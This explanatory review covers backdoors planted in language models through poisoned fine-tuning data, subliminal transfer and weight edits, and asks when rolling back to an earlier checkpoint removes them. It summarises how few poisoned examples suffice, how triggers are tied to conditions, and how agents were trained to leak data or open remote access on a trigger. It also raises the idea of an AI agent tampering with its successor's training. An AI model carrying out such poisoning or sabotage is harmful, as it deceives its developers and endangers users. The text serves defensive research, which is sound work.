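# Fine-tuning backdoors in language models and rolling back to earlier versions

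## Fine-tuning, backdoors and saved model versions

A language model is a program that predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one) from the text before it. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller dataset chosen for some purpose, such as answering questions or sorting insurance claims. Someone who can influence that data, or the model files, can add a backdoor. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour, added on purpose, that appears only when a chosen cue, the trigger, is present.

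Developers save copies of a model, known as checkpoints, as they train it. An owner who discovers a backdoor may want to roll back the model by replacing it with an earlier checkpoint. Whether this removes the backdoor depends mostly on when the backdoor entered the model, which the owner often doesn't know.

### How fine-tuning changes a model

Whatever a model has learned sits in its weights, which are large tables of numbers, billions of them in a big model. Training changes these numbers in small steps. At each step the training program runs a batch of examples through the model and computes the loss L, a number that is high when the output is far from the wanted output. It then works out how the loss would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss:

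W_{t+1} = W_t − η∇L(W_t)

Here W_t is the weights after t steps, ∇L (the gradient) is the list of slopes, and η (the learning rate) sets the size of the step. If a weight is 0.500, its slope is 2 and η is 0.001, the weight moves to 0.498. Real training programs add refinements, chiefly a running average of recent gradients, but the principle is the same. The gradient of a batch is an average over its examples, so a poisoned example, one that an attacker added or altered, changes the weights in the same way as a clean example.

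Over a whole run the steps add up:

W_T = W_0 − η(∇L_0 + ∇L_1 + … + ∇L_{T−1})

W_0 is the base model from which the run starts. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, writes the total change as ΔW = W − W_ref, where W is the suspect model and W_ref is a trusted reference. This difference contains both the ordinary task and any backdoor, mixed together.

In supervised fine-tuning, each example is a prompt paired with a good answer, and the loss is the sum of −log P over the answer's tokens, where P is the probability the model gave to the correct token. A token given a probability of 50% adds 0.69 to the loss, and one given 1% adds 4.6. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program or a second model scores them, and the update makes high-scoring answers more likely. An attacker therefore has to corrupt the written answers in supervised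 fine-tuning, but the scores or the human comparisons used to train the scoring model in reinforcement learning.

The two methods also seem to change models differently. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found that, in one 32-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning shifted predictions more broadly, while reinforcement learning shifted them at relatively few tokens. *Spectral and Subspace Dynamics of LoRA in Supervised Fine-Tuning and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites work that found sparser weight changes under reinforcement learning as well. However, these findings come from ordinary training, and a smaller change is not necessarily harmless.

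An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains and stores separately while the base model stays frozen. For LoRA, the most common kind, *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents* (2026) gives the working weights as W_0 + (α/r)BA, where W_0 is the frozen base weights, B and A are two thin matrices, r is their narrow dimension and α is a scaling constant. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and r = 16, the adapter holds about 131,000 numbers, under 1% of the matrix's 16.8 million. That is still large enough to hold a backdoor, but an owner who has kept the base model intact can detach the adapter and recover the base exactly.

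### What makes a backdoor a backdoor

An attacker needs two things at once, and researchers measure them separately. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the usual formulas:

- attack success rate = triggered inputs that produce the attacker's output ÷ all triggered inputs
- clean accuracy = correct answers on inputs without the trigger ÷ all such inputs

A working backdoor has a high attack success rate and barely changes clean accuracy, because the owner would notice if ordinary answers got much worse. Khilar's small test models answered questions about capital cities, and a short phrase at the start of the prompt made them agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. Attack success was close to 1.00, and clean accuracy stayed at about 0.88.

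Triggers can be patterns as well as phrases. In their survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) list long text templates, topics and cues that carry over from one language to another, and they suggest thinking of a trigger as a conditional pattern. They also distinguish backdoors from what they call safety alignment drift, where further training weakens a model's refusals in general. Drift needs no trigger, and even harmless-looking training data can cause it. It is often easier to find because it shows up on ordinary prompts.

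Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model to approve expense claims or refer them to a person, but someone has poisoned the training data so that the model approves any claim that mentions one particular supplier. The firm tests the model on 1,000 past claims and it gets 950 right, as a clean model would. If that supplier appears on one genuine claim in 100,000, the chance that the test includes even one such claim is about 1%. Even then, the result would be one wrong approval among some fifty ordinary mistakes. A bigger test of the same kind would help very little. Guessing the trigger is also impractical, because the vocabulary of 49,152 tokens that most of Khilar's models used allows about 2.4 billion possible triggers of just two tokens.

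Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured this in a real model, an adapter that sorts prompts into attacks and harmless requests. Clean accuracy was 0.957 without poisoning and 0.957 with it. The share of attacks that the adapter caught when no trigger was present also stayed the same, at 0.917. Attack success meanwhile went from 1.7% to 100%. This is one small model with a single training run on each side, so the exact match is partly luck, but an owner looking only at the usual scores would have had nothing to go on. (The 1.7% is a useful reminder that a clean model sometimes makes the attacker's mistake by accident, so an attack success rate means little without a clean model for comparison.)

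### From pretraining data to the copies in use

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) describes training as a sequence of phases, each starting from the weights produced by the previous one: pretraining on a huge general collection of text, sometimes a middle phase on more specialised data, then training on a much smaller target set.

The details are secret for most commercial models, but the K2 Team (2026), a group at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, published the whole history of six models in *K2-Horizon*. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens. It then averaged four late checkpoints and trained the average on about 1.9 trillion more tokens. From that model it made five specialists using reinforcement learning, merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised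 fine-tuning. Across the six models, the team released a total of 23 quantized builds, which store the weights at lower precision so that they run on smaller machines, as well as adapters that speed up text generation.

Two features of this chain matter for rollbacks. First, the base model of the five specialists is itself the product of several earlier stages, any of which could have gone wrong. Second, the merged model is built from all five specialists, so a backdoor in one would make the merged model and everything after it suspect, even if the other four were clean.

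Different people can reach different links of the chain:

| Who | Where they could enter | Where a clean version might still exist |
|---|---|---|
| Outsider | Public text and code collected for pretraining; user ratings that feed later training | Before the phase that used the material, which for pretraining may mean starting again |
| Data supplier | Purchased or crowdsourced fine-tuning data | The base model of the run that used the data |
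| Insider | Private training data, training code, stored weights | The last checkpoint from before the tampering |
| Model distributor | A published base model or adapter | For an adapter, the base model without it; for a base model, only outside the user's own checkpoints |

Outsiders have the easiest access to training data but the least control over the result. Pretraining datasets are sometimes lists of web addresses, and the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that an attacker may be able to buy expired domains on those lists and change their content. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, point out that such an attacker cannot tell whether the planted text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. They think an insider has better odds with fine-tuning data, because an insider can study the filters first. They also suspect that companies expect attacks to come from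 the internet and so vet this data less carefully. They mention AI agents as possible attackers too. An agent that works on a laboratory's code could tamper with the training of its successor through the same route as a human insider.

Banerjee and Aarne are less worried about direct changes to the weights, since a developer can compare the damaged model with its logged checkpoints and loss curves. That seems right for the crude damage they discuss, such as zeroed weights or added noise. Their argument is less reassuring for careful edits, because Li and colleagues describe a method that ties a trigger to a target output while barely affecting normal performance. Banerjee and Aarne do make an exception for swapping one whole weights file for another, and recommend checksums and signed checkpoints to guard against it.

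An attacker who distributes a model or adapter needs no access to the victim. Lelle's attacker publishes an adapter for others to download. The user can check the well-known base model against a published hash (a short fingerprint of the file), but has no comparable way to check how a stranger trained the adapter. NIST observes that separate organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. The firm that discovers a backdoor may therefore hold only the last few checkpoints of a model trained mostly elsewhere.

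### What a rollback undoes

The sum of steps given earlier shows what going back does. Returning to checkpoint k leaves

W_k = W_0 − η(∇L_0 + … + ∇L_{k−1})

and every later step disappears, honest and poisoned alike. It would be nicer to subtract only the poisoned steps. That doesn't work, because the training program computed each gradient at weights that all the earlier steps had already moved, so the honest steps after the attack also bear its influence. NIST accordingly counts retraining from scratch or from a checkpoint as the exact way to remove the influence of particular records, and adjustments to the finished weights as approximate.

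A rollback undoes only what happened after the chosen checkpoint, so W_0 and the first k steps remain. Whether it removes a backdoor therefore depends on the compromise point, the earliest moment at which the attacker influenced the weights or anything used to make them.

Suppose the expenses firm downloaded its base model in January. It fine-tuned the model on its own records in February, on examples from a data supplier in April, and on staff corrections in June. In August it finds the backdoor, which behaves the same whether the attacker altered the supplier's file in March or the base model before January. In the first case, the February checkpoint is clean but the April and June checkpoints are not. In the second, the firm has no clean version to go back to.

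The definition includes the data because a firm that returns to its February version and then repeats the April run on the same file puts the backdoor back in. A checkpoint's training history also matters more than its date. A checkpoint saved in late March, after the attack, would still be clean if neither it nor any version it was built from had been trained on the altered file.

Rollbacks are routine in large training runs, and usually no attacker is involved. The K2 Team rolled back its largest model 40 times during pretraining, and 35 of those rollbacks followed a sudden jump in the loss. One jump, near step 199,555, recurred at almost the same place each time the team resumed from the checkpoint at step 199,500. It stopped when they went back to step 196,000.

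Unlike a jump in the loss, a backdoor may give no visible sign during training. Even large changes in behaviour may not show up in the loss. In one of the smaller K2 models, the score on a standard knowledge test fell by about 28 points at one checkpoint and then recovered, with no jump in the loss. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes an easier case, in which the developers found an error in how they had split their data and knew which stretch of fine-tuning it had affected. They discarded that stretch and rebuilt the stage.

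Hardware faults resemble backdoors more closely. A faulty chip can return wrong numbers without reporting an error, and these can corrupt the model's weights. In *SCOUT*, Wang (2026) notes that the newest checkpoint may already contain the corruption, while going back much further throws away good work. Wang proposes certifying checkpoints during training by having several machines repeat the same calculation and comparing the results. This would not catch poisoned data, because healthy machines would all learn the same backdoor and their results would match.

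How far back an owner can go also depends on which checkpoints they kept. The K2 Team saved a checkpoint about every 250 steps but deleted most of the older ones, usually keeping one every 5,000 steps, or around 168 billion tokens of training for its largest model. According to *LayerCheck* (2026), a checkpoint normally includes the optimizer state, which contains a running average of recent gradients. If an owner restored old weights but kept the newer optimizer state, gradients from the discarded steps would still affect the next training steps.

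### Stopping the harm and recovering

People use "rollback" for two different jobs. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), NIST's general guide to computer security incidents, separates three tasks. Containment keeps an incident from spreading, eradication removes the attacker's footholds and ways in, and recovery returns systems to normal operation.

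A rollback used for containment can be quick and rough. The expenses firm could switch to its February model, or send all claims to a person, on the day it discovers the backdoor, before anybody knows how it got in. The older model only has to be less dangerous than the current one for a while. It may have the same backdoor, so it makes sense to limit what it can approve in the meantime.

Recovery involves the much stronger claim that the attacker's influence is gone. To make that claim, the firm needs good reason to believe that the February checkpoint predates the compromise point, and it has to deal with the supplier's file before training again. Nelson and colleagues advise checking backups for signs of compromise before restoring them, and checking the restored systems again before they go back into use. In ordinary software, these checks often have something definite to look for, but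 a backdoored checkpoint can pass every routine test. The firm would therefore rely heavily on its provenance record, if it has one, which is the protected record of the data, code and steps that produced each version.

The firm should also keep the compromised model but take it out of service, since comparing it with earlier versions may help to date the attack. Replacing the model on the firm's own server does not fix copies elsewhere. A quantized build on an employee's laptop, or a merged version that a partner downloaded in May, still has the backdoor until someone replaces it.

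## Experiments with poisoned fine-tuning examples

Researchers who implant a backdoor usually mix triggered examples with ordinary ones. Training on triggered examples alone tends to make a model misbehave even without the trigger, which is why choosing the ordinary examples takes much of the attacker's skill.

### How a mixture teaches a condition

Consider the expenses firm again, and a dubious claim that ought to go to a person. Suppose the model has only two weights: a, its general readiness to approve such claims, and b, its extra readiness when the claim mentions one particular supplier. Then

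P(approve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

where t is 1 if the supplier's name appears and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at zero, so the model approves half of these claims.

A poisoned example pairs a dubious claim that names the supplier with "approve" as the right answer. Raising either weight would make that answer more likely, so a training step with a step size of 1 raises both to 0.5. The model now approves 73% of dubious claims that name the supplier, but it also approves 62% of those that don't. With more examples like this, the model would approve nearly everything, and the firm would soon notice.

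The next example is the same claim without the supplier's name, with "refer" as the answer. It lowers a by 0.5 and leaves b unchanged, because b has no effect when t is 0. The two changes to a cancel out, but b still rises. Further steps lower a and raise b until the model approves the claim with the name and refers it without the name. A real model has billions of weights, but they too have to fit both kinds of example, and only the trigger distinguishes them.

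Souly, Rando and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests only when a trigger phrase followed them (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). For every poisoned example, they included a harmful request without the phrase, paired with a refusal. The rest of the data was harmless questions and answers. One model they examined closely complied with 96% of triggered requests and refused all the untriggered ones. It had learned the trigger fairly precisely, since it also refused 93% of requests that ended in a similar-looking but different phrase.

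Contrast examples can also make a trigger out of something much vaguer than a phrase, which leaves an auditor with no odd word to search for. In *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, the security company AISLE demonstrated this with models that repair software flaws. The models added a harmless extra line only when the code came from the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The training data included other projects in the same programming language and other operating-system kernels, which tied the behaviour to the Linux kernel alone.

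### How many poisoned examples it takes

Souly and colleagues found that attack success depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They kept the model and training settings the same, varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and ran each combination of clean and poisoned data five times. Researchers had previously described poisoning by percentage, which suggested that a bigger dataset would dilute an attack.

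Fine-tuning GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public service gave much the same result. In one version, the trigger made the model answer in German. Attack success passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest, so the percentage of poisoned examples would have been a very poor predictor of the attack's success.

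For the Llama experiments, they fitted a curve to the results:

attack success ≈ 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. The β required for any given level of success grows extremely slowly, with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Going from 1,000 examples to 100,000 adds only three or four poisoned examples. The curve is more reliable for the general shape of the relationship than for exact figures. It levels off at 86%, below the 96% in the model described above, and Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would behave similarly over the range they tested.

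The two-weight model may explain why diluting the poisoned examples has so little effect. An ordinary example has no effect on b, so adding thousands more doesn't undo the change the poisoned examples made to it. A longer run doesn't weaken each poisoned example either, since with batches of 32 it still makes up a thirty-second of its batch.

Clean data does have some effect in a real model. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of the run, a long stretch of clean training afterwards brought attack success down almost to zero. Spreading the poisoned examples throughout the run worked best. The learning rate also mattered. In the German experiment, the attack needed 90 poisoned examples at the lowest rate they tried and 20 at the highest. The number needed is therefore near-constant only for a given model, behaviour and training method, so there is no universal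 limit that a data supplier could be told to stay under.

Their pretraining experiments kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of clean data. They trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters (individual weights) from scratch, and 250 poisoned documents were enough to make models of every size produce gibberish after a trigger, but 100 were not. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Bigger models may learn more from each example, which could have hidden some of the effect of diluting the poisoned documents with more clean text, but the two smallest models gave similar results when trained on half or double the usual amount of text.

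*Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) tested whether larger models are easier to poison. The researchers fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, ranging from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. Every dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were harmful. Because the dataset size was fixed, the number and percentage of harmful examples rose together, so the study cannot show which of them matters.

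Only one of their three datasets contained a backdoor. It taught models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and vulnerable code when it gave the next. The other two taught political bias and general compliance with harmful requests, and larger models clearly learned those faster. Larger models also tended to learn the backdoor faster, but the effect of size was smaller and could plausibly be due to chance (p = 0.13 after five passes through the data).

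Without Google's Gemma-2 family, the backdoor trend becomes statistically significant in every pass but the first. This isn't very persuasive, because Bowen and colleagues singled out Gemma-2 after seeing its results, and on the backdoor data they estimated only about a 64% probability that its trend is truly reversed. They also cite the 2024 *Sleeper Agents* experiments, in which safety training removed backdoors less well from larger models, although results on scale in the survey by Li and colleagues complicate that finding.

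### Poisoned agents

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by opening web pages, looking up customer records or running commands on a computer. Its fine-tuning examples are usually step-by-step transcripts of whole tasks. A backdoor in an agent can do damage even if no one reads or believes what the model writes.

In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained agents to send a user's confidential information to an outside server when a trigger appeared in a web page or a tool's output. They used two standard tests, τ-Bench, in which agents handle customer-service tasks, and WebArena, in which they complete tasks on websites. The models were Llama-3.1-8B and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5, from 3 to 32 billion parameters.

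On τ-Bench, they added poisoned examples to 4,000 clean examples of a shop's customer service. Forty had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. On WebArena, with about 45,000 examples, the backdoor first showed an effect at 225 poisoned examples, and 454 gave 99%. The customer-service task thus needed fewer poisoned examples than the web task, but they made up a higher percentage of the data, so neither the number nor the percentage needed on one task can be assumed to hold for another. Because the amount of clean data stayed the same within each task, these results are consistent with Souly and colleagues' finding but don't test it.

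Because of the sharp jump between 80 and 100, a defender's small pilot run on part of a supplier's data could look clean, and the full run could still cross the threshold.

With 200 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on the smallest model, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, and more than 99% of the time on the three larger ones. The wording of the trigger also mattered. On WebArena, at a 5% poison rate, a natural-looking trigger of 100 tokens worked 98% of the time, while a random string of the same length worked 8% of the time. Raising the poison rate to 25% increased the random string's success rate to 59%, but the agent then succeeded at only about 11% of its proper tasks.

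In the most worrying experiment by Boisvert and colleagues, the attacker needed no access to the training data. Developers often collect transcripts by running a strong "teacher" model on real websites and tools, then train a smaller model on them. Boisvert and colleagues hid instructions in the pages and tool outputs that the teacher would encounter. The teacher sometimes followed them, and those transcripts became training data. Poisoned transcripts made up 5% of the τ-Bench data and 2.3% of the WebArena data, and attack success reached 100% and 92% respectively.

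The trigger was the hidden instruction itself, which the smaller model sometimes obeyed even without this training. Boisvert and colleagues found that, without it, the instruction worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena. Fine-tuning made the model obey the instruction reliably.

The best of four safety filters caught 69% of the poisoned WebArena transcripts, with no false alarms. But it missed 372, more than the 225 at which the backdoor began to appear in the direct-poisoning experiment. If the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned transcripts, a filter that removes most of them may still leave enough for the backdoor to work.

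In *Kerkoporta*, Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) studied backdoors in coding agents, which write and run software on the user's machine. The attacker is a model distributor who controls the whole fine-tuning process and publishes the resulting model for download. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters to delete files, leak the user's commands or open the machine to remote control when a trigger appeared. They paired each poisoned transcript with a matching one that lacked the trigger, in which the agent continued with its task.

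This backdoor required far more poisoned examples. Syros and colleagues started with about 2,400 clean transcripts and tested the trained agents on tasks like those in training and on five unfamiliar open-source projects. The command-leaking attack never succeeded on the unfamiliar projects at any tested poison rate up to 10%, or about 240 poisoned transcripts, although a similar number of documents, 250, was enough for the gibberish backdoor. When 25% of the transcripts were poisoned, the three attacks succeeded 33% to 63% of the time on those projects, and at 50% they succeeded 84% to 95% of the time.

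They express each rate relative to the clean transcripts. Once the trigger-free twins are included, 50% means 1,200 poisoned transcripts out of 4,800, or a quarter of the mixture. (As they point out, these rates are not comparable with the 0.1% that Hu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, which is a share of the pretraining text.)

A data supplier would struggle to poison a quarter of a customer's training set, but a distributor could do so easily because nobody else sees the data. The victim can still go back to the original Qwen models, which are public.

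In the main tests, the backdoor never fired without the trigger, except in one attack on a 9-billion-parameter model, where it fired in 5% of trials. Syros and colleagues could also make it work in only one harness, the software that connects a model to the user's tools. It then worked in 63% of trials with the smaller model and 95% with the larger one. It never worked when they ran the same models in a different harness, so even careful testing there would have missed it.

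Anyone reading the agent's reasoning at the right moment could see the backdoor at work, although the final reply to the user might mention only the completed task. These models write out their reasoning before acting, and the poisoned transcripts included reasoning that openly noted the trigger. When Syros and colleagues left that out, the backdoor's success rate on unfamiliar projects fell from 95% to 1% for the smaller model and from 84% to zero for the larger. They expect that attackers could learn to hide this sign of the backdoor, and cite other work that has already done so.

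In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft blog post of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints can make coding agents run malicious code. Minnich and two of the other contributors also worked on Kerkoporta, so the post is not independent confirmation of Kerkoporta's results.

### Why Kerkoporta adds reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning implanted the backdoor but made the agents worse at their tasks. The training transcripts came from a much larger model, and the agents were trained to imitate its steps whether or not those steps suited them. They seem to have picked up its long-winded reasoning, because they ran out of time more often. For the larger of the two agents, timeouts on one test of 500 software problems doubled from 46 to 92.

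In the reinforcement learning that followed, the agent attempted each practice task several times and a program checked the results. Each attempt then received a score relative to the others:

advantage = reward − average reward of the group

If one attempt in four succeeds, the average is 0.25. The successful attempt gets +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so training makes the steps of the successful attempt more likely. The agent learns from what works in its own attempts, which is better suited to repairing its skills than more imitation.

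The backdoor survives because ordinary practice tasks don't contain the trigger, so the bad behaviour never appears and never lowers the agent's reward. In the two-weight model, this is training with t always at 0, which leaves b unchanged. Boisvert and colleagues saw the same thing when they trained a poisoned agent with reinforcement learning on 200 clean tasks. Its success on ordinary tasks rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success stayed between 99% and 100%.

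The table shows scores from Syros and colleagues' command-leaking attack. TerminalBench-Lite consists of command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified of real software problems. Figures in brackets exclude attempts that ran out of time.

| Model and stage | TerminalBench-Lite (%) | SWE-bench Verified (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 (42.8) | 42.9 (51.8) | – |
| 4B, after supervised fine-tuning | 24.1 (37.9) | 38.1 (49.7) | 94.8 |
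| 4B, after reinforcement learning | 35.6 (58.4) | 40.9 (51.1) | 96.2 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 (51.3) | 54.3 (59.2) | – |
| 9B, after supervised fine-tuning | 35.8 (50.5) | 47.4 (56.9) | 84.1 |
| 9B, after reinforcement learning | 36.5 (57.8) | 47.3 (57.9) | 83.8 |

Syros and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning recovers most or all of the lost performance. That is fair for the smaller model, but it holds for the larger one only if timeouts are excluded. The larger model's full score on SWE-bench Verified didn't recover at all, and timeouts would surely matter to a user waiting for an answer.

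The comparison with the original models also doesn't show how much of the initial damage came from the poison. Syros and colleagues cite work in which clean fine-tuning lowered small coding models' scores by about five points, and the drops here are between five and seven. Much of the loss may simply come from fine-tuning a small model on another model's transcripts.

### Would a poisoned model reach production?

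Some researchers doubt that much can be learned about real attacks from laboratory backdoors. On the forum LessWrong, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that cheap supervised fine-tuning often damages a model so badly that nobody would deploy it. They trained a few hundred backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and compared them with versions fine-tuned on clean data.

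Their results are more mixed than the argument suggests. On three common tests of reasoning and knowledge, the backdoored models scored about the same as the clean ones, and most of them showed no sign of the bad behaviour without the trigger. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, scores changed by between −7.5 and +10 points. The more serious side effect appeared in models with a backdoor that switched off refusals. When Hughes and colleagues tried thousands of other words in place of the trigger, many also worked. The poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general, and a routine safety test could well detect this.

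In Souly and colleagues' experiment, poison wasn't the main cause of the damage from fine-tuning. Their original Llama model answered 95% of questions correctly on an easy science test. Accuracy fell to 75% after fine-tuning with poison and to 50% after fine-tuning on the same amount of data without poison. These results come from one model of each kind and 100 questions, and part of the loss came from answers in the wrong format. An owner comparing either fine-tuned model with the original would have seen that something was wrong. Souly and colleagues suspect that better harmless data would have prevented the damage.

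The agent studies partly answer the objection. Boisvert and colleagues' poisoned agents did about as well on their tasks as agents trained on clean data, and far better than the untrained model. In the hidden-instruction experiment, success on τ-Bench rose from 23% to 44%, so a developer would have seen an improvement and had little reason to investigate. Performance held up because the agent could carry out the harmful action alongside the real task. When they instead trained the WebArena agent to leave its task for an attacker's website, it completed only 5% of its tasks. Kerkoporta shows that a determined attacker can repair some of the damage afterwards.

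Neither study looked for the side effects that Hughes and colleagues found, such as a general vulnerability to manipulation. The agents were also small and not very capable. The poisoned WebArena agent in the hidden-instruction experiment completed 16% of its tasks. These results don't show that a poisoned model would pass a large developer's release tests. They are more worrying for people who download free models and choose them mainly by benchmark scores, because a poisoned model can score as well as a clean one, or better.

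## Experiments with harmless-looking data and direct weight edits

The poisoned examples in the previous section showed both the trigger and the bad behaviour, so someone reading the training data could in principle have found them. Researchers have also implanted hidden behaviour by training on data that shows neither, and by changing a model's weights directly. In these cases, an investigator may learn less from reading the examples than from finding out which model wrote them or who could change the weights.

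### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's output can pick up a trait of the teacher even when the output has nothing to do with that trait. They instructed a teacher to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A student fine-tuned on the numbers also came to prefer owls. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that this worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model.

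Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer an explanation. As a model reads text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. An instruction to love owls shifts them by a roughly fixed amount:

h′ ≈ h + v

Here h is the activations without the instruction and v is the shift. The shift makes the model favour owls and slightly changes which digits it picks. A student that learns to imitate those digits learns a similar shift, so it also comes to favour owls. In a different model, a preference for owls changes the choice of digits differently. When Blank and colleagues applied such shifts to a model called OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers written by a Qwen model with the same trait.

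Dubiński and colleagues showed that a backdoor can pass to a student in this way. They fine-tuned teachers to answer in French if the prompt contained a female name and in English otherwise, then trained three students on the teachers' number sequences. The students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, compared with 95.5% for the teachers. The students never answered in French on the other prompts.

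This backdoor is much weaker than those ordinary poisoned examples can produce, even though the students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token, which contain more information than the text alone. With text alone, Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million number sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17.0% before falling to 8.5%.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect in open models disappeared when they trained all the weights instead of an adapter. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions placed before a conversation. One student named wolves in 50.4% of its answers under the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% with no system prompt. An investigator who tests a model under different instructions from those used in training could therefore miss an inherited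 trait.

A model can also pick up a trait from the scores another model gives it. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a student model wrote all the text itself, and a judge model with a hidden preference ranked its attempts. The student picked up the preference from the rankings, but not when the judge was built on a different model from the student. An owner investigating such a case would need the scores and a record of which judge gave them.

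### Traces of a subliminal transfer

The data may look meaningless to a person and still reveal the trait. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make a dataset most likely:

minimise −log P(data | instruction)

In theory, the teacher's real instruction gives the best score. Their method recovered, from number sequences alone, an instruction naming the right animal in 18 of 20 runs. It even worked on some datasets that had not passed the trait to a student. However, a teacher that acquired its trait through fine-tuning may have no short instruction to recover.

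The student's weights can also reveal its hidden trait. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly a student's adapter pushed the base model towards each of 12,688 English words. The hidden trait ranked first for 24 of 30 students and in the top ten for all of them. For the cat students, the top word was "kitten". The method needs the base model but not the training data.

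These preferences were for simple things like animals and colours, and a backdoor may be harder to describe in one word. Khilar read backdoor triggers from weight changes, but those backdoors came from ordinary poisoned examples. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 cases on two small models. However, an attacker who knew the method could train the model to hide this trace while keeping the attack success rate at 1.00.

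Subliminal learning also creates a risk after a rollback. Suppose the expenses firm returns to its February model, then fine-tunes it on explanations that the backdoored version wrote in July. Traits pass most easily between models that share a base model, as these two do, so deleting every explanation that mentions the supplier might not be enough. Discarding everything the backdoored version wrote would be safer, but the firm can do that only if its provenance record shows which model produced each dataset.

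### Inductive backdoors

An inductive backdoor depends on what the model already knows. Researchers at Truthful AI, a research group, and MATS, a research training programme, developed the idea, and Banerjee describes two of their experiments in a separate essay. In one, they fine-tuned a model on 90 facts that matched Hitler's biography, such as a liking for Wagner. No single fact identified him, but the model put them together and took on a Hitler persona, including views that were not in the training data.

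In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model to behave like the good Terminator from the second film. The trigger was telling the model that the year was 1984, when the first film is set. It then adopted the goals of that film's evil Terminator. As Banerjee and Aarne point out, neither the trigger nor the bad behaviour has to appear in the training data.

An investigator who searched the data for "1984" might therefore find nothing. The evidence is in the pattern the examples form together, which is easier to see with some idea of what to look for. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested filters on two datasets from this research, the Hitler facts and a set about Israeli dishes. A judge model given a full description of each attack flagged every poisoned example in both. A filter based on unusual word counts caught all the Hitler examples but none of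 the dish examples.

People screening new data don't have such a description, but after an incident, an investigator knows what the model did and can look for examples that might together have caused it. This is a good reason to keep old training data, even if it passed every check at the time.

### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues' own attack defeated even a filter built to detect its specific target. They gave a teacher model ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of 52,000, and told it to answer briefly and with a positive attitude to some target, such as the United Kingdom. They then removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns linked to the target, or in which a judge model detected fondness for it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to be concise.

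Students trained on this data were much more likely to name the target when asked about their favourite things. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target after training on data written by Google's Gemma-3. The informed judge was given the target, the method and the teacher. For the last column, another model rewrote every answer.

| Target | 10% of examples removed at random (%) | After informed judge (%) | After rewriting (%) |
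|---|---|---|---|
| Catholicism | 64 | 66 | 44 |
| Ronald Reagan | 80 | 64 | 60 |
| Stalin | 33 | 22 | 8 |
| United Kingdom | 50 | 56 | 44 |

The informed judge flagged only 1.4% to 5.8% of the poisoned examples. A less informed version of the judge flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, so these rates are no better than false alarms. Draganov and colleagues call the reductions in attack success marginal, which seems too dismissive of rewriting, since it lowered the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Even so, rewriting didn't reliably stop the attack.

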